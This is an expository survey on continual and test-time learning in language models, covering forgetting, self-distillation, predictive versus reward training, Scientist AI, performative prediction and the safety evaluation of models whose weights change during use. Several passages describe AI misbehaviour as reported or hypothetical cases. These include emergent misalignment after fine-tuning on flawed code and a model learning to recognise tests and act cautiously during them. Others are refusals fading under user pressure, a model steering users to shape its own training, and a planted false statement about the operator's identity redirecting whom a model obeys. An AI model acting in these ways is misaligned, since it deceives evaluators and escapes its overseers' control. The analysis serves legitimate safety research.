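An example shows how reward keeps the divergence low. Suppose that for a picture of a 4, the network gives "4" a probability of 0.6, "2" 0.2 and "7" 0.2. Rewarding any even answer removes the "7" and raises "4" to 0.75 and "2" to 0.25. The KL divergence from the new probabilities to the old ones is log 1.25, or 0.22. If the label supplied in SFT is "2", training pushes the probability of "2" towards 1 and the divergence towards log 5, or 1.61. Both networks would be perfect at the new task, but the second would be much further from the original. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under simplifying conditions,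 reinforcement learning with a yes-or-no reward reaches whichever perfect solution has the smallest divergence of this kind.

Reinforcement learning reduces forgetting by keeping the network close to the original model, but reward is only one way to do that. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on the set of correct labels closest to the network's existing predictions caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. SFT on the answers of a model already trained by reinforcement learning matched that model's results. A method without reward could therefore cause just as little forgetting if its targets were close to what the model would already produce.

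Next-token prediction on a court opinion does not have this property. It trains the model to give higher probability to the sentences a judge wrote, and the training signal is strongest where the model had given them the lowest probability. Shenfeld and colleagues say they don't know why divergence on a new task disrupts old ones, or whether the pattern holds in the largest models.

Another 2025 result seemed to show that reinforcement learning protects old abilities by confining its updates. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared published models before and after training. Reinforcement learning left between 68.5% and 96% of the weights unchanged, while SFT left only 6% to 15% unchanged. The weights that reinforcement learning changed were spread over nearly every matrix, and the updates had almost full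 rank, unlike those of a low-rank adapter. The researchers then repeated two of the training runs, updating only the weights that had changed the first time. The resulting models were nearly identical to the fully trained ones and did as well or better on almost every test. But the researchers could identify which weights to update only after a full training run.

Reinforcement learning updates looked sparse because of rounding, at least in the experiments of Shenfeld and colleagues. Engineers often store weights in a 16-bit format called bfloat16, which keeps only about two or three significant digits. Near 0.02, neighbouring values are about 0.00012 apart, so a change of 0.00001 to a weight is lost. When the researchers repeated the training with 32-bit numbers, the models performed the same but the updates were no longer sparse. The sparsity is therefore poor evidence that confining an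 update to a small subnetwork prevents forgetting, and may only show that reinforcement learning makes many tiny changes. Evidence for confinement has to come from direct tests, such as the sparse memory experiments of Lin and colleagues.

### Self-distillation without an external reward

If closeness to the original model is what matters, a model might get it by training on its own answers without anyone scoring them. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, introduced SDFT for this purpose. It is a form of context distillation. A teacher copy of the model sees the question x and an expert's worked answer c, while the student copy sees only the question. The loss is

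ℓ(θ) = Σ_y p(y | x; θ) log [ p(y | x; θ) / p(y | x, c) ]

The sum weights each answer by the student's own probability, so the system trains on answers that the student writes. On tool-use questions, the original model got 42% right and the teacher got 100%, though the teacher had been shown a correct answer. The teacher's outputs were also closer to the original model's than those of a model trained with SFT were (a KL divergence of 0.68 against 1.26). When a single model learned three skills in sequence, it kept the earlier ones with SDFT, but with SFT it lost each skill soon after moving on to the next.

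The group also ran tests with new facts, using about 200,000 tokens of Wikipedia articles on natural disasters in 2025. The indirect questions in the table, such as which countries needed international aid that year, depend on the new facts without mentioning them.

| Method | Direct questions, all details correct | Indirect questions |
|---|---|---|
| Next-token training on the articles | 9% | 7% |
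| SFT on questions and answers | 80% | 80% |
| SDFT | 89% | 98% |
| Original model with the right article in its prompt | 91% | 100% |

Next-token training fits the no-reward condition best, but it did far worse than the other two training methods. The comparison somewhat favours those two, because they included training on questions about the same articles. The lawyer's system would have to generate such questions from the opinion.

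SDFT avoids an external reward but not the mathematics of reinforcement learning. Shenfeld and colleagues show that its gradient is, on average, the one that reinforcement learning would use with the reward

r(y) = log p(y | x, c) − log p(y | x; θ)

For example, if an answer has a probability of 0.05 without the worked example and 0.2 with it, its reward is log 4, or 1.39. An answer that the worked example makes less likely gets a negative reward. The earlier form of context distillation trains on the teacher's answers without scoring any answers, but it did consistently worse in the experiments. A designer who excludes even implicit rewards therefore gives up some of the benefit.

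The method also takes about 2.5 times as much computation as SFT and four times as long, and some forgetting remains. With a 3-billion-weight model, it did worse than SFT because the teacher learned too little from its prompt, but it beat SFT by four points at 7 billion weights and seven at 14 billion. The student sometimes picks up phrases such as "Based on the text", although it was given no text.

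Later results on forgetting are mixed. *Continually Post-training Small Models via Synthetic Self-distillation* (2026) reports almost no forgetting on 14 benchmarks after medical training, averaged over three models. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Denser ≠ Better*, found the opposite with SDPO, a related method whose teacher sees feedback or solutions. They trained models on mathematics, science, tool use and coding in turn. After the first stage, SDPO scored 56% on a mathematics competition, compared with 45% for GRPO and 33% for the original model. After the last stage, SDPO's mathematics score had fallen to 34%, and its tool-use score was 10%, down from 49% before any training. GRPO finished above the original model in every category.

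The problem seems to be a feedback loop between teacher and student. If the teacher's weights follow the student's, the teacher picks up any quirk the student develops, and the student is then trained to reproduce it. When the teacher moved 5% of the way towards the student at each step, the model collapsed after the third subject. In training on mathematics alone, updating the teacher only every ten steps raised the average score from 65.3% to 71.8%.

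Wang and colleagues also found that forgetting was worst on tasks moderately different from the training subject. Very similar tasks usually improved, and very different ones mostly improved or stayed about the same. The interference formula would predict roughly this pattern, since a related task relies on many of the same weights but may need different answers. For the lawyer's model, an update on one state's contract law may damage its knowledge of another state's contract law more than its knowledge of bread recipes. A mask that protects only the weights used by general background text would not prevent that damage.

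### Testing a model that no longer stands still

*When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2026) starts from the usual practice, in which developers train a model, freeze it, evaluate it and then release it. A government institute that tests the model for dangerous capabilities can assume that users will get the same weights. If the model learns during use, each interaction may move it away from the version that was tested. Version numbers, documentation and one-time audits also lose much of their meaning, and after an accident it is harder to tell whether the original training or later learning was responsible.

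The essay's example is a coding assistant that updates its weights whenever users accept, reject or correct its suggestions. Over six months, it might learn hacking techniques from legitimate conversations with security researchers. It might refuse fewer dangerous requests, because users who object to a refusal usually turn out to have good reasons. It might also learn to recognise tests and behave more cautiously during them. Its refusals could also fade through ordinary forgetting, because they depend on the same weights as everything else.

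A system without reward avoids part of this, because user pressure reducing refusals depends on training the model to satisfy users, which a next-token loss doesn't do directly. But a model trained to predict text from security researchers will still pick up their techniques, and forgetting can still weaken its refusals. If the text contains conversations in which an assistant gives in to pressure, predicting them would also teach the model to give in.

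One concern in the essay is that a continuously tested model would also train on the tests. An evaluator can largely avoid this by testing a copy of the model and deleting it afterwards. If the model is reset after each input, testing before release can remain valid, but only if the evaluator leaves the updates switched on. The evaluator then needs to test the original weights together with the update rule, using inputs long enough to change the weights as much as real documents would.

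*How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, a 2026 forum analysis, classifies lasting updates by whether they are bounded and whether they are legible. An update scheme is bounded if the model cannot drift arbitrarily far from the version that developers tested. It is legible if people can read what the model has learned, as they can when it keeps notes in plain text. The analysis describes unbounded, illegible weight changes as the most dangerous combination and expresses hope that companies won't release such systems to the public.

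It gives several reasons why a model's goals might change during use. Developers choose training data partly to avoid bad side effects, but nobody screens the material a model encounters during use for such effects. An agent might also reconsider its goals when two of them conflict. An ordinary model loses whatever it concludes when the conversation ends, but a model that keeps learning could store the conclusion. Agents that share memories or weight updates could then spread it. These arguments rely on analogies, mostly with people, and the analysis offers little experimental evidence for them.

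According to the analysis, developers can build a large artificial memory for a test, but they would find it hard to simulate the chains of events that months of real work produce. They could instead test the model at regular intervals during use, but this would be expensive. The analysis expresses cautious optimism that ordinary tests would be enough for text-based updates that are sufficiently bounded.

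### What a small change offers an overseer

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative proposes limits on drift, logs of what a model learned, a separation between stable and changeable parts, and continuous certification. Localised updates would make all of these easier. A log of 1.38 million changed weights and the text that caused the change is small enough to keep for every update. An engineer can also freeze the weights outside the mask and check automatically that they haven't changed. But someone reading the log can see only the source text and which weights changed, not what the change does.

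Undoing the latest update is easy, since the system can restore the old values. Undoing an earlier one is harder, because each later gradient depends on the weights at the time. Suppose one weight starts at 0 and each update moves it halfway to a target. A first text with a target of 4 moves the weight to 2, and a second with a target of 3 moves it to 2.5. Subtracting the first change leaves 0.5, but a model that had never seen the first text would have ended at 1.5. To remove the first text completely, the system has to return to an earlier copy and repeat every later update, so it must keep the later texts, which is a problem if they are confidential. Updates with separate masks reduce the difficulty but don't remove it, since a change in one layer alters the inputs and errors used to compute updates elsewhere.

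The usefulness of a limit on drift depends on what the overseer measures. In the digit experiment of Shenfeld and colleagues, different measures of weight change explained between 34% and 58% of the variation in forgetting, while the divergence between outputs explained 96%. Saka's comparison of stored facts with a distilled rule suggests the same. A limit on output divergence, measured on recent inputs and a fixed set of safety questions, would therefore be more informative than a limit on the number of changed weights, but it would still miss changes that appear only on questions nobody asks. The initiative suggests also checking after each batch of updates whether the internal mechanisms behind refusals are intact, but acknowledges that current methods for finding such mechanisms assume a fixed model.

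Even a small change to the weights can have broad effects. In the parameter decomposition experiment, training one number destroyed a small model's German, because that number scaled a whole component.

The most worrying evidence comes from narrow fine-tuning. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with undisclosed security flaws. On selected questions unrelated to code, the model then gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time, such as that AI should rule over humans. The researchers called this emergent misalignment. Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues later produced the effect with a single rank-one adapter, the smallest kind.

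Betley's group used ordinary supervised training, so leaving out reward doesn't prevent the effect. A few gradient steps on one court opinion are unlikely to do anything similar, because the group trained on thousands of examples with the same flaw. A model that keeps its updates permanently is closer to the experiment. If used at a security firm, it might process thousands of files of vulnerable code in a month, and every update could stay within its mask.

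## Whether learning without reward stays non-agentic

Betley's group made a model hostile without reward, so leaving reward out doesn't guarantee good behaviour. The design depends on the narrower claim that training on prediction doesn't push a model towards choosing outputs for their effects. That claim is fairly secure for one gradient step on an existing text, but much less so for a model that learns for months from people who act on its answers.

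### Update rules, models and systems

An update rule is non-agentic if the weight changes it makes don't depend on the effects of the model's outputs. A model is non-agentic if it doesn't select outputs for their effects on the world. A whole system, including the software around the model and the tools that software can use, is non-agentic only if no part of it selects actions for their effects.

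An agentic system can contain a non-agentic model. Suppose a law firm's software drafts three letters to the other side and uses a predictor to estimate how likely each is to lead to a settlement. The estimates are 20%, 35% and 50%, so the software sends the third letter. The system is agentic because it chooses a letter for its expected effect, even though the predictor only estimates probabilities. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) also accept, in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, that a system may be agentic when its predictor is not.

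A non-agentic update rule can also modify an agentic model. If reinforcement learning has taught a model to flatter lawyers, a next-token training step on a court opinion starts from weights that produce flattery and is not designed to remove it.

### Why prediction might add no goals

Suppose a model is equally likely to tell the lawyer that her case is strong or weak. Its developer gives it a reward of 1 if she renews her subscription and 0 if she doesn't, and she renews only after good news. The slope of the expected reward with respect to the gap between the two answers' raw scores is 0.5 × 0.5 × (1 − 0) = 0.25. Each update therefore makes good news more likely, whether or not the case is strong. After many such updates, the model might pursue renewals in situations that never came up in training.

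A next-token step on the court opinion has no comparable term. It uses the gradient of −log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁; θ), where xₜ is a word that the court has already published. The loss doesn't depend on what the lawyer does after reading the answer, so two models that give the same probabilities to the court's words have the same loss, even if one model's answer would win her case and the other's would lose it. The step therefore can't select weights for the effects of their outputs. If no step can, the reasoning goes, a long series of steps should add no goals to a model that had none.

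For this argument, the distinction between reward and loss matters less than whether the training signal depends on what the model's output caused. TTRL rewards answers by majority vote, so it fails the no-reward condition, but it doesn't reward effects on the outside world because nothing that happens after an answer affects its score. A predictive loss can depend on the output's effects if the system measures the loss on events that the model's forecasts have changed.

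The conclusion about goals is also less certain than the claim about gradients, because a loss that doesn't favour goals might still produce them as a by-product. Predicting a chess player's next move well, for example, requires something like planning. *Using predictors in corrigible systems*, a forum essay on keeping AI systems open to correction and shutdown, therefore separates goal-seeking in a model's text from goal-seeking by the model. A predictor that continues a bank robber's diary will write plans for robbing banks, but this doesn't mean it would distort its other predictions to help a robbery succeed.

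The essay argues that an ideal predictor can't distort its predictions in this way, because any distortion would raise its loss. For example, if an event has a 70% chance and the predictor gives it 90% to influence a reader, its expected loss rises from 0.61 to 0.76. Training would push the prediction back towards 70%. But this argument assumes perfect calibration and excludes cases in which several different predictions would each come true if made. The essay accepts that even an ideal predictor can write dangerous instructions if someone has it continue a dangerous text.

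### Scientist AI

The most developed version of this idea is Scientist AI, which Bengio and others proposed in 2025 as an alternative to AI agents. In the 2026 version, a Predictor estimates the probability that a statement is true given a fixed dataset. Separate software decides what to do with the estimates, so that engineers can inspect the part of the system that acts. As a guardrail, the Predictor also estimates how likely an action is to cause a specified harm, so that the software can block the action. *AI Safety* (2026) gives the example of an agent that proposes installing a software patch. It treats the Predictor as one of several components, including independent verification and operational controls.

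Bengio and colleagues require training to be consequence-invariant, meaning that the objective, the update rule and the choice of which saved version to release must not depend on the effects of the Predictor's answers. The Predictor can still forecast those effects. For example, it can learn that a gloomy forecast would frighten investors, as long as training doesn't favour or penalise it for frightening them.

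Their main theorem bounds the probability that training produces a dangerous Predictor:

P(dangerous) ≤ C × R

R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors at any level of loss, before training changes the odds. C is the most that training can multiply this share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the probability of getting a dangerous Predictor would be at most one in a million. Bengio and colleagues expect R to be tiny because serious harm would take many coordinated false predictions. They expect C to be small because training uses no direct signal about which Predictors are harmful. Both expectations rest on arguments rather than measurements, and the bound is reassuring only if the product of R and C is small. The bound also covers only harm that originates in the Predictor, not harm from misuse, honest mistakes or agentic software built on top of it.

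Test-time learning breaks some of the conditions on the Predictor, which has to be stateless (its answer depends only on the current query) and whose dataset stays fixed during a training run. Engineers may add later observations to the dataset for another run. A model that keeps its updates is not stateless, but one that resets after every document arguably is, since the same document and question lead to the same temporary weights and the same answer.

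The training data also differ, because Scientist AI converts most text into records of who said what. A claim from a flat-earth website becomes a record that the website made the claim in 2025, and the Predictor separately estimates whether the claim is true. The court opinion would become a record that the court wrote that silence can count as consent. The conversion is meant to teach the Predictor to explain why people write what they write, whereas next-token training teaches a model to continue their text. Bengio and colleagues state requirements for the conversion but give no finished algorithm. Their theorem would give little support to the lawyer's model, which trains on the raw opinion.

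### Predictions that change what they predict

A model can't change a court opinion that is already published, but it can influence later ones. If the model helps a lawyer write a brief, the court adopts some of the brief's wording, and the model then trains on the court's new opinion, the model's earlier output has shaped its training data.

*The Parable of Predict-O-Matic*, Demski's informal story about a prediction machine, connects this problem to oracle AI (systems that only answer questions) and to optimisers that might form inside a trained model. Suppose a man often asks such a machine what he will do next, and tends to do what it predicts. Its predictions make him slightly more regular. The machine learns the new pattern, and its next predictions make him more regular still. The man and the machine drift towards predictable behaviour, although nobody designed either to seek it.

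John_Maxwell (2019), in *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic ($100 prize)*, considers a machine whose model of the world includes something called the Predict-O-Matic, which it may not recognise as itself. Such a machine could still get into this loop without self-awareness, because the feedback runs through the man's behaviour and the new data.

Bengio and colleagues discuss the problem under the name performative prediction and cite 2020 work by Perdomo and others. A small example shows what gradient descent does about it. Suppose a model announces a probability q that a bank will fail, and customers react to the forecast, so that the actual chance becomes

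f(q) = 0.1 + 0.8q

The only forecast that matches the resulting chance is 0.5. Its expected squared error is 0.25. A forecast of 1 makes failure 90% likely and has an expected error of only 0.1. A forecast of 0 makes failure 10% likely and has the same low error. A forecaster that cared only about its record would therefore announce either certain failure or certain survival. With y for the outcome, 1 for failure and 0 for survival, the full slope of the expected error E[(q − y)²] is

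2(q − f(q)) + f′(q)(1 − 2q)

The second part comes from the forecast's effect on the bank. Ordinary training leaves this part out because it treats the recorded outcomes as fixed. At q = 0.9, the first part is 0.16, so an ordinary step lowers the forecast. The full slope is 0.16 − 0.64 = −0.48, so a step that included the effect on the bank would raise it. If the developer refits the model to new outcomes after each round of forecasts, the forecast goes from 0.9 to 0.82, then 0.756, and approaches 0.5, while the expected error rises from about 0.15 to 0.25. The best reply to the worry about Predict-O-Matic is that the gradient leaves out the forecast's effect on the world, so training moves towards the honest forecast even though a manipulative one would be more accurate.

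The reply removes an incentive, but forecasts can still affect what they predict. Suppose someone puts a heart on the table whenever the forecast of a heart is above 50%, and otherwise draws a card at random. Forecasts of 25% and 100% are then both accurate. Refitting a forecast of 40% leads to 25%, while refitting one of 60% leads to 100%, so the starting forecast determines the final one. If a model answers "yes, a heart", that does not show it is influencing the world in order to be right. It might answer "yes" simply because it expected itself to, in which case the prediction was honest.

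Scientist AI handles such cases by treating the released forecast as an action. A forecast is consistent if

q = Q(y | x, do(release q))

where Q is the Predictor's probability for y in context x and "do" means that the Predictor takes the release into account as a cause. When several forecasts are consistent, the separate software chooses among them by explicit rules. Someone still has to decide whether to frighten the bank's customers, but an engineer can read the rule that decides it.

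Bengio and colleagues also give an example in which accuracy doesn't determine the forecast. A point moves left or right along a line, and the forecast itself sets the chance of a step to the right, anywhere from 25% to 75%. Every forecast in that range comes true, so a predictor can steer the point and still be accurate. Their formal version of consequence-invariance requires the predictor to treat mirror-image futures alike, so any push at +3 must have an equal and opposite push at −3. Such a predictor can't drive the point to +5 from both sides, since that takes a push to the right at both +3 and −3. They acknowledge that it can still drive the point to 0.

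### An outer loop that sees the consequences

The reply about gradients applies only to the inner loop. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, 2020) tested what happens when a second process selects among learners by how well they perform in use. They call an incentive hidden if a learner could do better by changing its own future inputs but wouldn't learn to do so, even with enough capacity and training.

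Their simplest test uses only prediction. At each step, the learner guesses two numbers drawn at random around zero, so guessing 0 for both gives the lowest expected error on that step. But if the guess for one particular number is above 0.5, the other number is exactly zero on the next step. A guess just above 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the expected squared error now, but lowers it by 1 on the next step if the other number normally has a variance of 1. Ordinary gradient descent almost never learned to guess this way.

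Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side. After every interval, it ranks the learners by their error on the last step, replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth, weights included, and randomly adjusts settings such as the learning rate. With large populations, many runs now settled on guesses above 0.5. Each learner's loss was unchanged, but learners whose guesses happened to drift above 0.5 had easier numbers to predict, so population-based training copied them. Shorter intervals allowed more frequent copying and led to more failures.

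In another test, an agent repeatedly plays against its own previous move and trains only on its immediate reward. Defecting earns 0.5 more than cooperating in the current round, but cooperating raises the next round's reward by 1. Agents that maximize only immediate reward should defect, and with plain training they did. With population-based training, they often cooperated, even when the interval was a single step and the outer loop's time horizon was no longer than the agent's.

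Krueger and colleagues attribute this to a correlation between cooperating and having a high reward. An agent that is cooperating now was probably cooperating a moment ago, so its current reward tends to be high. They found the same effect without an outer loop, using Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of each action's reward. In three of five runs, the agent kept cooperating 80% to 90% of the time. It rarely switched actions, so it mostly saw cooperation after cooperation, which gives a reward of 0, and defection after defection, which gives −0.5. As a result, the two actions looked about equally good. An engineer therefore can't tell from the objective alone whether a learner will ignore the future.

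The most realistic experiment simulated a news site. A small network predicted which type of article each user would click and recommended articles accordingly. Recommendations made users more interested in similar articles, and users who disliked what they saw came back less often. The researchers ran 20 trials with and without population-based training, using 20 learners and judging them by accuracy every ten steps. Population-based training made the predictions accurate sooner, but it also changed users' interests faster and further, and changed the mix of users faster. At the same level of accuracy, it caused more change than plain training when accuracy was above 60%, but less when accuracy was below that.

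As a remedy, they tried rotating learners through separate copies of the environment, so that one learner's investment benefits the next. In the two simple tests, this reduced the unwanted behaviour to near the level of plain training, although cooperation still reached 20% with ten learners and one-step intervals. It did not work on the simulated news site.

The researchers built these environments so that outputs would change later inputs, and population-based training is an unusually strong outer loop because it copies entire networks. The experiments show that the incentive can return, but they don't measure how often it does in real products. Many test-time learning systems already have an outer loop. The outer loops from Sun and Li's group and from Tandon and colleagues don't bring the incentive back, because they score updates on recorded text, which outputs can't change. SEAL's outer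 loop uses reward, but it bases that reward on fixed questions about a passage.

A loop that runs on live use would be different because it can favor update rules that influence users. If a company tries 20 update rules for a month and keeps the one that best predicts its users' messages, a rule that makes users more predictable has an advantage, even though every gradient step is plain next-token prediction. A single choice among 20 rules carries at most log₂ 20, or about 4.3 bits of information, which is too little to specify an elaborate strategy. Automating the comparison and repeating it every day would be much closer to population-based training. Bengio and colleagues rule this out by requiring developers to choose among saved versions using only the fixed dataset. A company that releases whichever version did best with customers would break that requirement, even if it never thought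 of this as reinforcement learning.

### Goals in the text and in the starting weights

Even without feedback, learning to predict text can teach a model to behave like an agent, because much of the text is written by people, who have goals. Bengio and colleagues suspect that language models pick up human drives such as self-preservation this way. *AI Safety* suggests this could explain some misbehaviour that doesn't help with a user's task, such as breaking safety rules to protect another AI system. Neither work separates the effects of pretraining from those of later training with reward, so this explanation remains a hypothesis.

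The same can happen during use. Suppose the lawyer's model trains on ten years of emails from a negotiator who bluffs. It gets better at predicting bluffs, so it may write one when asked to draft the next email. The update rule is still non-agentic, but it may make little difference to the recipient whether the model has become agentic or has only learned to write like an agent.

Predictive training can improve a model's play at a game. A language model could write out a Go position with an estimated value for each of the 361 points, imagine the likely next moves and their replies, and then write the position again with corrected values. Next-token training on this text would teach the model to give the corrected values immediately. Repeated over many games, this should make the model a stronger player, much as self-play strengthened AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program. The loss would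 be ordinary text prediction, but the procedure that writes the text compares moves by whether they lead to a win, so the goal of winning enters through the data. Nobody seems to have tested this with a language model. The method would also fail the stricter condition that the loss come from the input alone, since the model writes its own training text.

The starting weights pose a more immediate problem. Developers tune nearly all current assistants with human feedback or other rewards, and a next-token step on a court opinion doesn't undo that training. If the tuning left the model with a tendency to please, the tendency remains except where the update happens to interfere with it. Training a new model from scratch would avoid tendencies left by earlier rewards, but it would be very expensive for the lawyer's provider. Bengio and colleagues train their Predictor from scratch because their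 safety guarantees rely on training it on text converted into records of who said what. They suggest that experiments that start from a pretrained model could be a useful comparison.

A model that already has goals could also exploit the updates. If it can tell that it will be trained on the conversation, it might steer the user into writing text that pushes the weights in a direction it prefers. The loss would correctly treat the user's messages as given data, even though the model had steered what they said. The argument from the gradient shows at most that learning adds no new goals, so it doesn't rule out this kind of steering by a model that already has them.

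### Whether an imitator can keep learning

Some alignment researchers hope to build safe AI by pure imitation. A model that copies a trustworthy person closely enough should do what that person would do, with no goal of its own. But people keep learning for years, and two researchers have publicly debated whether this safety argument would still hold for an imitator that did the same.

The critic accepts that imitation can capture a snapshot of what a person knows, but doubts that it can capture how the person works out a new subject over months. He thinks a model can follow in context what someone figures out in a few seconds, but that anything longer requires changes to the weights. If engineers add a separate learning rule to make those changes, imitation no longer accounts for all of the model's behaviour. He gives the example of a Pac-Man player trained to imitate people who were kind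 to the ghosts. If the player then keeps learning by reinforcement from the game's score, it will quickly stop being kind to them.

The defender replies that the added learning could keep the same objective. The model would still learn to predict sequences, only over longer periods, and it would learn new things because the people it imitates do. He sees no reason in principle why better algorithms couldn't imitate a person faithfully for longer.

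The critic replies with an example from chess. Suppose engineers train AlphaZero until it reaches a rating of 2500, about grandmaster level, and record every stage of its improvement. They train a second network on these records, then freeze its weights and have it continue the improvement to 3500. The critic is confident that it would fail, because the only practical way to find out what a learning algorithm does after millions of further steps is to run those steps. A network that ran them would be running AlphaZero's learning algorithm, not imitating it. He thinks a frozen network would also fail to reproduce the way a person's expertise grows over years. The defender agrees that the frozen network would fail at chess today, but he thinks a future imitator could succeed if it had access to the game and played about as many games as AlphaZero.

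The defender describes two loops when pressed on how the weights would change. The outer loop trains the model only on imitation, and teaches it how to update itself during use. The inner loop carries out those updates, either as real gradient steps or in the model's internal activity. The critic grants that imitation could in principle identify which learning algorithm a person uses, if engineers had already written down a family of algorithms that includes it. But he argues that they would first have to invent a learning method powerful enough to belong in that family, and he expects human learning to rely centrally on reinforcement. The defender agrees that a strong continual learning method has to come first. He has also become less sure that large changes are needed, and now leans towards thinking that occasional fine-tuning, or training a model on its own reasoning, may be enough.

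Existing test-time training supports the defender's point that a model can keep changing its weights without a switch to reward. Sun and Li's group and Tandon and colleagues each built networks with both loops and used a predictive loss in the outer loop. But the updates in Tandon and colleagues' model improved prediction without improving recall of a hidden pass-key, which is far short of what a person learns in months of study. The critic's doubt about capability stands until someone shows a predictive learner mastering a subject it didn't know.

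Keeping the same loss doesn't fully preserve the safety argument either. The argument holds only if the model imitates a trustworthy person. Training the lawyer's model on the opinion moves it towards predicting the judge, and training it on the negotiator's emails moves it towards predicting the negotiator. A trustworthy person who read those emails would learn how the negotiator bluffs without starting to bluff. To imitate that person, the model would need to train on what they wrote after reading the emails, and such data don't exist for most documents a model will see.

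### What confining the update adds

The argument from the gradient also applies to a masked update if the system computes the mask from the input and some background text, as the rule for memory slots does. The masked step then depends no more on the effects of outputs than the full step does. But an outer loop can also select the mask rule. If a company keeps whichever rule leaves its users happiest, user happiness acts as a reward that influences which parameters are updated.

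A mask might also keep learning from changing a model's goals. If engineers knew which weights held the model's honesty or its willingness to accept correction, they could freeze those weights and update the rest, but nobody knows how to find them. Even a component chosen for German also affected Italian, and a goal is harder to find because it might show up only in rare situations.

Freezing the right weights might not be enough to preserve a behavior. Suppose a frozen part of the network triggers a refusal whenever an internal feature for dangerous requests is above 1. An update in an earlier layer lowers the feature from 1.2 to 0.9 for some requests. The model now answers those requests, even though the frozen weights haven't changed.

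Engineers could instead restrict learning to a small region of the network without locating the goals. Lin and colleagues did this for other reasons when they froze everything except the values in a memory layer. The rest of the network, including whichever parts hold its goals, then stays exactly as the developers tested it. This is the most useful feature of a localised update, but it preserves bad goals as well as good ones, so it makes sense only if the original model was trustworthy.

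Newly stored information can also change how a model pursues a goal that hasn't changed. Suppose a model follows instructions from whoever it takes to be its operator. If someone puts a false statement about the operator's identity in a document, and the model stores it in a memory slot, the model may start taking orders from the wrong person, even though the weights that make it follow instructions are the same as before. To catch this, an overseer would have to test the model's behavior after the update.
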